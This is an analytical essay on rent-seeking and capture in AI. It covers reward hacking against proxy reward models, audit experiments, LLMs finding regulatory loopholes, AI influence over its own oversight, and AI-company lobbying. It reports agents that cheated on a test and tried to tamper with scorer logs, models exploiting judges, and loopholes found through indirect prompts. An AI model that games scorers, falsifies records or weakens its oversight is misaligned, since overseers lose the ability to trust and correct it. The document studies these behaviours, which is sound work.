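Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs. Cheating on the test's tasks is reward hacking, while falsifying records that a scorer relies on would be tampering with its inputs. The break-in was an attempt to learn about the scorer, which could have helped with either.

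This is stronger evidence than an experiment with an artificial series of tasks, because nobody set out to produce the behaviour. But it doesn't settle the dispute over Turner's objection. The agents may have wanted a high score, or training may have strengthened a habit of investigating scorers that carried over to this test. The agents' transcripts aren't enough to be sure which, since noze reports that 7 per cent of those the investigators examined were spoofed.

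## What do language models do when trained against a flawed judge or rulebook?

Researchers can choose a scorer, train a small model against it in a laboratory and measure what happens to the quality the score should reflect. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face incident with a different scorer to see whether the agents would have behaved differently.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a simple 2026 experiment in which a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The automatic checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two right and earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the same reward as doing the whole task. As training went on, the reward rose and the share of correct answers fell.

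Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer and use its predictions as the score. This score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality people want.

### The reward model as a regulator

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, treated the model in training as a firm and its reward model as the regulator. They used openly available language models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each against a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model, with three runs per pairing.

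Their standard of true quality was the average score from two larger reward models, which they called the gold reward. The two smaller reward models were equally accurate by this standard, each agreeing with it on about 80 per cent of test pairs. With both scores on the same scale, in standard deviations, they defined

rent = proxy reward − gold reward

capture index = 1 − (rise in gold reward ÷ rise in proxy reward)

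If training raises the proxy reward by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the capture index is 0.4, so 40 per cent of the apparent improvement does not reflect better quality. An index above 1 means quality fell.

After 600 training steps, the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen model and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama model. In one Qwen run, the gold reward stopped rising at about step 370 while the proxy reward kept rising.

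"Rent" here means a gap between two scores. Tullock counted the resources people use up competing for a privilege, which the capture index doesn't measure. A model that needed ten times as much training to reach the same scores would have the same index. "Capture" is also a loose term, because the models exploited a reward model that stayed fixed throughout training, which is reward hacking.

Wang, Du and colleagues define deadweight loss as the fall in gold reward from its peak to the end of training. This loss never exceeded 0.10 standard deviations, so they conclude that the rent was mostly a transfer. But economists compare a distorted market with what buyers and sellers could have had without the distortion, not with the market's own peak. A Qwen model trained directly on the gold reward finished 0.57 standard deviations above the one trained on the Qwen-based reward model, so the loss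 is much larger by that comparison. Some of the gap may come from the gold-trained model exploiting flaws in the gold reward, but judges from an unrelated model family also rated that model more highly.

### Different judges, different faults

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen-based one gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama-based one gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. To see what the language models had learned, the researchers asked them about 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws and towns, and asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

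| Model | Trained against | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered | Answered ordinary questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nothing yet | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based judge | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama-based judge | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Nothing yet | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen-based judge | 100% | 10% | 30% |
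| Llama | Llama-based judge | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The models already fabricated most of the time, and training against the Qwen-based judge removed most of the exceptions. The Llama-based judge caused a larger change. Fabrication fell sharply, but the Llama model also stopped answering nearly all ordinary questions. Similarly, Krueger found that the method of allotting import licences determined which kind of waste people produced.

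Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion followed a different pattern and became no more common in training. Both reward models scored such answers about the same as others, although the gold reward was much lower for them. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that a fault persists if the judge misses it and becomes more common if the judge rewards it. This is plausible, but they tested it on only two judges.

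A model also has to produce a fault before training can strengthen it. Some language models used as judges will mark an answer correct if it consists only of an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that, before training, only 19 of a model's 174,760 answers fitted any of 14 known patterns of this kind. It argues that a list of a judge's flaws doesn't tell us which ones a model will exploit. Training easily strengthened the habit of inventing details because the models already did it.

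Such tricks are rare, which may also explain why Wang, Du and colleagues found no answers containing text addressed to the grader. That text would have been the closest thing to lobbying that this experiment allowed.

### Judges from the same family

The reward models scored answers from models in their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than the answers' quality justified. The researchers call their test of this bias the revolving door, although no staff move and no job is at stake. The bias is closer to Kwak's idea of cultural capture through a shared background.

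This favouritism was a constant bonus. Among models that had drifted equally far from their starting points, the capture index was 0.002 higher under a judge from the same family, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.10. The experiment therefore rules out a large increase in capture under a same-family judge, but not a modest one.

The quality of the judge mattered much more. When the researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one the judge rated highest, the capture index was 0.42 for judges trained on 5,000 pairs of answers and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

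### Small fines and large ones

Wang, Du and colleagues then added audits, checking a random share of the model's answers in each training run. A checked answer received the gold reward instead of the proxy reward, minus a fine proportional to any rent above a tolerated level. They set the fines so that the expected fine was the same whether checks were rare or frequent. For an answer with rent 0.1 above the tolerated level, the fine was 5 if they checked 2 per cent of answers and 0.5 if they checked 20 per cent, so the expected fine was 0.1 in both cases.

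In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, these policies should deter equally well. The table shows how often the independent judges preferred the Qwen model's answers after this training to its answers before.

| Share of answers checked | Fine per unit of excess rent | Judges preferred the trained model | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
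| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in checking added about 4 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). This is probably partly because a rare, enormous fine makes the training algorithm change the model drastically in response to a handful of answers, which adds noise. People who consider breaking a law don't learn this way, so the result is weak evidence about human deterrence.

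A policy that checks 20 per cent of answers also needs ten times as many checks as one that checks 2 per cent. More checks bring more of the gold reward into training, which would improve the model even without fines. To test for this, the researchers checked 5 per cent of answers without fining any, and the judges preferred the trained model 68.0 per cent of the time. Fines therefore seem to account for about two-thirds of the gain at the 5 per cent rate.

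They also tried targeted audits, which checked any answer that the Qwen-based judge scored much higher than the Llama-based one did. These raised the figure to 73.1 per cent but checked 8.2 per cent of answers instead of the planned 5. The gain per check was about the same as with random audits.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) found a very different result on programming problems. Targeted audits nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs, while random audits left it at 36 to 56 per cent and used about twice as many checks. The type of fault may explain the difference. About a quarter of the programming answers were outright cheats at the start, whereas the rent in the other experiment was spread across ordinary answers as formatting, length and unsupported detail.

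A targeted audit rule has a threshold, and people often adjust to thresholds. Some taxpayers, for example, report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Wang, Du and colleagues looked for the same bunching in training. They found 3.7 per cent more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and the share of answers above the threshold rose, so this is at best a weak sign of evasion.

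All of these models are small, and the gold reward and the judges are models too. The judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86 per cent of test pairs, which is reassuring, but models can miss the same errors, ones that only people would notice.

### Why unmeasured qualities suffer

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a general explanation for such results. In their model, an answer has many qualities, an evaluator measures only some of them, and the AI system has limited effort to divide among them. Let w be how much people value a quality, r how much the evaluator rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, how far the score drives the system's behaviour instead of what people value. The system then acts as if the quality were worth

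λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluator measures it

(1 − λ)w if it doesn't

Suppose people value accuracy and clarity equally, but the evaluator measures only clarity, with w and r both equal to 1. If effort has the same diminishing returns as in the earlier model of a person dividing time between production and politics, a system puts 80 per cent of its effort into clarity when λ is 0.5 and 99 per cent when λ is 0.9. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that explanations of this type don't require a malicious agent.

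Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the system never divides its effort in the best way, whatever the training method. But they assume that λ is above zero, so the score itself always has some influence on the system. The proof doesn't show how strong that influence is in any real system.

They also argue that the problem gets worse without limit as a system gains tools, because the ways tools can interact multiply faster than anyone can test them. This assumes that more of the value is lost as the measured share of qualities shrinks, which can be false in their own model. In the example with λ at 0.5, measuring one quality out of two loses about 5 per cent of the achievable value. Measuring one out of 100, with the same weights, loses about half a per cent, because the system divides its effort sensibly among the other 99.

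Both results concern an evaluator that the system can't affect. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would also put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, which would be more like a firm influencing its regulator. They say they haven't proved this.

### Searching rulebooks for gaps

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used written regulations in place of a reward model. Their test, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two come from real regulations with loopholes that regulators later closed by amendment. The researchers removed those amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 settings contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

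In each setting, a language model with 30 billion parameters reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes plans to score as highly as possible. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model works out which actions each plan involves and calculates the score, which becomes the reward. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the second model writes a patch, a new rule that closes the loophole, and later plans must obey it too. The first model writes six plans in each of ten rounds.

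Recall is the share of a regulation's real later amendments that match at least one of the model's plans, and precision is the share of the model's plans that match a real amendment. The researchers compared training with three ways of using the same model without training it.

| Method | Precision, real rules | Recall, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
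| Training by reward | 90.85% | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans at once | 84.34% | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 79.32% | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and varies earlier plans | 78.73% | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Training did best on the real rules, but the untrained model had already matched more than half of the amendments by writing 60 plans. In the invented worlds, those 60 plans beat training by more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that training helps most when a rulebook has many gaps to find one after another, and the planted settings mostly have only one. Even if they are right, the model had much of its ability to find loopholes before this training.

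Training may matter more in other settings. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in a test of tool use 0.6 per cent of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The comparison covers only one family of models.

Memory could also explain some of SocioHack's results. The real loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have read about them and how they were fixed. But memory can't explain everything, because the model also found about half of the planted loopholes, including those in invented worlds.

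The scores depend on another model's judgement of whether a plan matches an amendment. That model agreed with the human verdict on 93 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked. The two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83, so these matches are hard to judge. One plan matched nine of the ten amendments in its setting, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may give broad plans too much credit.

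The model might also have been exploiting quirks of the simulator instead of gaps in the rules. To test this, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

### What the safeguards missed

The model often refused when the researchers asked it outright to find a loophole, but almost never when they asked it to score as highly as possible, even though it produced the same kind of plan. When they later asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative.

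Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found, probably because a plan that complies with the rules triggers few penalties. Changes to the training method did little better. In three settings, the best of these changes lowered recall to 57 per cent, from 70 per cent without any defence. The researchers didn't test human review or monitoring after deployment, so the results show only the limits of safeguards built into the model.

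Patching didn't stop the model from finding new loopholes either. They kept appearing when the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, although the highest scores mostly came early. Many patches banned one way of scoring points but left the underlying gap open, so the model's later plans complied with the new wording but used the same mechanism.

The model therefore influenced the rules only by provoking stricter ones, which is the opposite of what a lobbyist wants. It had no way to weaken a rule, stop a patch or change the scoring, so the experiment can't show whether it would have.

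In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects automated systems to exploit public rules on such a scale that they will amount to an "institutional DDoS", after the attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. SocioHack doesn't test this, because no plan ever reached a real official, court or competitor, and Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of damage. If Clark is right, how easy it is to search for loopholes may matter more than training by reward. The untrained model matched over half of the historical amendments with 60 plans per rulebook, and anyone with access to such a model can ask for that many.

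## How could AI systems influence their own oversight?

A model that finds gaps in a rulebook still leaves people in charge of the rules. An AI system has more influence when its overseers rely on its work, believe what it tells them or let it write the rules. It can have this influence without a goal, though a system that aimed to weaken oversight could exploit the same conditions.

### Doing the overseers' work

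According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies, where models increasingly do the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that its engineers' code output rose eightfold, though The Decoder considers the real productivity gain unclear.

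In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It noted that its own models had made these ratings. Judges from the same family can be biased, as the experiments with small reward models found, but a constant bias would not explain the rise. The rater can't have wrongly credited Claude with more than 1 per cent of the work in February, and its error could be much larger in August only if the rater had changed or had misjudged new kinds of work.

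Surveying people about AI models is not clearly better than testing the models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed and it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected to how Anthropic had presented the evidence. According to the investing site Webull, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its August report, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

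Anthropic depends on its models to do work it has to oversee and to make some of its measurements of that work. The Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing's engineers in a similar way, but Boeing also had a motive to mislead the agency. None of these sources reports that Claude distorted its work to appear safer.

Honest mistakes could still weaken oversight. Suppose a model writes monitoring software with 100 faults, and an independent reviewer would catch 90 of them. If the model reviews the software itself and can't recognize 20 of the faults, it will catch only 72, even if it finds 90 per cent of the other 80. That leaves 28 faults instead of 10.

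People may also stop checking. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that staff who have the final say over an AI system's suggestions may come to rubber-stamp them. People can trust a machine even after it has performed badly. In a 2016 experiment, a robot guided 26 participants badly through a building, and all of them then followed it in a simulated emergency, though it wasn't trying to win their trust. The effect may be weaker for auditors, who usually have more time to think than people in an emergency.

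### Persuading the overseers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Human persuaders chosen at random from the public could win £10, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

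| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | Further shift from AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

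In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Among participants who answered again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

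Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system could sway the people auditing it, but they didn't test this. Their participants were strangers in paid online studies, giving opinions on public policy, whereas an auditor can check records and may expect to be misled. The AI's advantage was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). The persuasive effect faded, but this is less reassuring for audits than for elections, because an auditor who approves a system today may not revisit the decision for months.

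The AI models in these experiments were following instructions to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots shifted political views without such instructions. Training could have a similar effect, because rewarding answers that people approve of also rewards whatever makes wrong answers convincing.

### Writing and approving rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), AI agents write the laws they live under. Five agents share a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round to survive. The fish left after each harvest double, up to a limit. Each round, agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that can cap catches, impose fines, move money or expel a member. A checker tests each proposal, the agents vote, and laws that win a majority stay in force.

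Rehm ran each setting 40 times, using eight language models. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 21 runs without laws and 30 runs with them. The difference is statistically significant before correcting for the six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211). When the fishery could no longer feed everyone, the agents avoided starvation in no runs without laws and in one run with them. Giving the community savings at the start raised that to 11.

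The agents often proposed expelling members so that the rest could eat, but they usually voted these laws down. Rehm then showed voters different versions of one such law. They approved it on 8 per cent of ballots when a preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and on 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen in a later round. Most voters mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes on the delayed version, so they hadn't overlooked it. Their judgment depended heavily on how the proposal presented its effects, which would matter if AI systems reviewed rules on people's behalf.

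Some votes looked self-interested. One model approved its own bills 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3 per cent of the time when it named the bill's author. But the agents' preferences could change sharply. When food was scarcest, agents approved their own removal 91 per cent of the time if given a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time if given one about self-interest.

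Rehm gave the agents the power to change the laws but not the voting system or the checker, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have weakened either. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people already use AI to draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and that politicians may come to rely on it for advice on which laws to pass and how to word them. Such a system could affect the law without having any goal, because its habits and mistakes could end up in the text.

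### Changing which rule works best

A new model can affect a regulator's choice even if nobody ends up using it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses records of 80,100 simulated games in which 13 language models bargained, traded or tried to persuade each other. It considers two parties who each choose a model to act for them, and a regulator who picks the market rules that give the fairest or most efficient result. It then adds one model at a time and recalculates everyone's best choice.

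In one example, the best rules give the two parties 0.49 and 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. When a new model appears, the first party would use it under those rules, lowering fairness to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that score 0.990, under which neither party uses the new model. The first party now gets 0.52 and the second gets 0.46.

After 43 to 53 per cent of releases, the regulator's earlier rules were no longer the best. This may not be a serious problem, because a change in the best rules can be an improvement, and keeping the old ones may do little harm. In the example, keeping them would have lowered fairness by only 0.014. The regulator in the study knows exactly how every model will perform and responds immediately, which no real regulator could do. The models are old, and the rules govern bargaining between their users, not the testing or monitoring of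 AI.

The new model in this example doesn't need a goal to change the outcome, because its availability is enough. A developer could time a release to benefit from this effect, but Shapira and colleagues didn't model that decision.

### Lobbying and loopholes

John Nay's 2023 paper *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* was an early demonstration of AI lobbying. Nay asked a version of GPT-3 whether bills in the US Congress were relevant to particular companies, and had it draft letters urging legislators to amend the relevant ones. The model classified relevance somewhat more accurately than labeling every bill irrelevant would have, but Nay didn't test whether the letters would persuade anyone.

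Models are now far more capable, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use them to hold text conversations with voters. It is unclear whether they are as good at persuading legislators. Mass lobbying by machine predates these models. In 2017 an American regulator received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Perhaps half used stolen identities, and many came from crude software. People chose what to lobby for in all these cases.

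Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) describes how AI could exploit rules without intending to. Schneier, a security expert, defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers did not intend or anticipate. Nobody can list everything they don't want, so an AI system told to maximize legal profit may find loopholes just by searching for the best answer. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to reduce emissions only during official tests. Schneier thinks an AI system told to maximize performance and pass the tests might find the same solution without any concept of cheating.

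Schneier also doubted that AI would soon find loopholes in most human rules, because a computer can search for loopholes only if it can interpret the rules and measure its success, and most human rules are ambiguous. That ambiguity now looks like a weaker defence, because the model in the SocioHack experiments found loopholes in regulations written in ordinary language, though only in simulation. Schneier expected AI to take much longer to find new ways of exploiting the legislative process itself, which would be closer to tampering than using a loophole is.

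He also points out that legislators, journalists or watchdogs could use the same tools to find loopholes in a bill before it passes. This would help only if someone then fixed the loopholes. A drafting error in the 2017 American tax law gave bereaved military families surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress took two years to correct it.

### Institutions that need people less

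Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slower process in which institutions stop serving people because they no longer need them. People influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by supplying labour, taxes and soldiers. Officials can also refuse orders. If AI does most of the work of employees, soldiers and officials, people lose much of that influence even if elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can become less responsive to them. Oversight would weaken too, because people might need other AI systems to review decisions too complex for them to follow.

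Human oversight of AI could weaken even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. This is the kind of selection Alchian described, and it could also favor companies that use their growing wealth to lobby for fewer limits on AI.

The argument is mostly a forecast. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the change they fear had not yet appeared in that measure. The comparison with oil states gives the argument some support, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive even when the state no longer depends on taxpayers.

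Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they treat technology as determining what society does and ignore organized opposition and conflict. People also act on their expectations. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Warnings about losing control to AI could similarly provoke resistance long before the loss occurs.

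Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think economic power can weaken it by shaping policy and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either. Its success probably depends on timing, since a strike or an official's refusal has much less force once a machine can do the job.

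## Are AI companies shaping the laws that will bind them?

The economics of rent-seeking applies directly to AI companies, whether or not it also describes the systems they build. These companies have a lot at stake, because Congress and many state legislatures are deciding how strictly to regulate them. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

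### Record lobbying, small sums

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, or about $5.8 million in all. POGO puts the total at about $7.5 million, 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which would make the companies hard to compare but don't explain why POGO's total is larger. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

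These sums are tiny next to the companies' sales. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* gives revenue for the same quarter as $10 billion at OpenAI and $17 billion at Anthropic, so OpenAI spent about 15 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue and Anthropic about 12 cents. Tullock's question of why firms spend so little on politics applies here too.

The lobbying disclosures list topics, but Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that they don't show whether a company supported a particular provision or got what it wanted. OpenAI, for example, discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Rival developers might need that protection to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, but firms that can talk freely might also agree to compete less.

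### Two networks with opposite aims

Far more money went into the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the larger donor network on the industry side, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws (pre-emption). Public First wants stricter safeguards.

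Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.98 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Nearly all of it came from a few people. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. An investor with stakes in many AI companies gets more of the benefit from a favourable law than a single company would, which may be how the industry got around free-riding.

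Leading the Future claimed in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders can't check this figure, because one affiliate is a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the other network, on condition that the money doesn't go to elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for policy work and put more of its other donations into campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

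NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives spending and results for both networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These totals probably include more than direct campaigning for Congress. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counts $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

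Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

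The two AI networks clashed most directly in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

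### Backlash

Leading the Future lost support because of its win over Bores. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of a plan to donate another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how much the public disliked AI and its data centres. But according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries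 because advertising does more there to make candidates known.

Both explanations are plausible, though the network lost its one large late bet. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a strongly Republican state.

Defeats like this don't prove that AI money hurt the candidates who received it, because Republicans lost almost everywhere. Elon Musk gave $486 million, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*. Polling and ballot measures are better evidence of a backlash. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

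Stigler's theory that industries acquire their own regulation assumes that voters don't notice what a favour to an industry costs them. With AI, voters did notice, and politicians responded. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### What has happened to the rules

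Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that will sit from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to what the industry wants, was already changing before then. As introduced by a Republican and a Democrat in July, it would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), and the president could veto the amended bill.

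Congress had refused the industry before, in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The industry's position has done better outside Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

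### Why would an AI company ask for rules?

Some AI companies have supported regulation as well as opposing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills on outside checks of AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state.

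In Stigler's view, established companies want rules that burden newcomers. Suppose a compulsory audit costs every developer $10 million a year. That would be about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. The established companies could also afford to help design the audit.

Another reading is that companies want as little regulation as possible, and support mild rules to avoid strict ones. The third is that they sincerely want protection against risks they share. A developer may want to spend longer on testing but fear that its rivals won't, and a serious accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. A law that binds everyone would deal with both problems.

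Public support for a bill fits all three readings. Some other kinds of evidence would separate them better.

| What to look for | Keeping newcomers out | Avoiding rules | Shared protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | Opposes them | Supports them if it also gains a weaker bill | Accepts them where small developers pose little risk |
| A strict national law that replaces state laws | Supports it if small firms must comply too | Opposes it or tries to weaken it | Supports it |
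| A rule that would delay its own next model more than its rivals' | Opposes it | Opposes it | May support it |
| Private requests to legislators | Ask for costly duties on everyone | Ask for weaker duties than it supports in public | Match what it says in public |

So far, the evidence on newcomers mostly counts against Stigler's reading. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which exempts most start-ups for now. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued in December that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. If he is right, a company that wanted to keep newcomers out should prefer 50 sets of rules, but most of the industry's lobbying has been for a single set.

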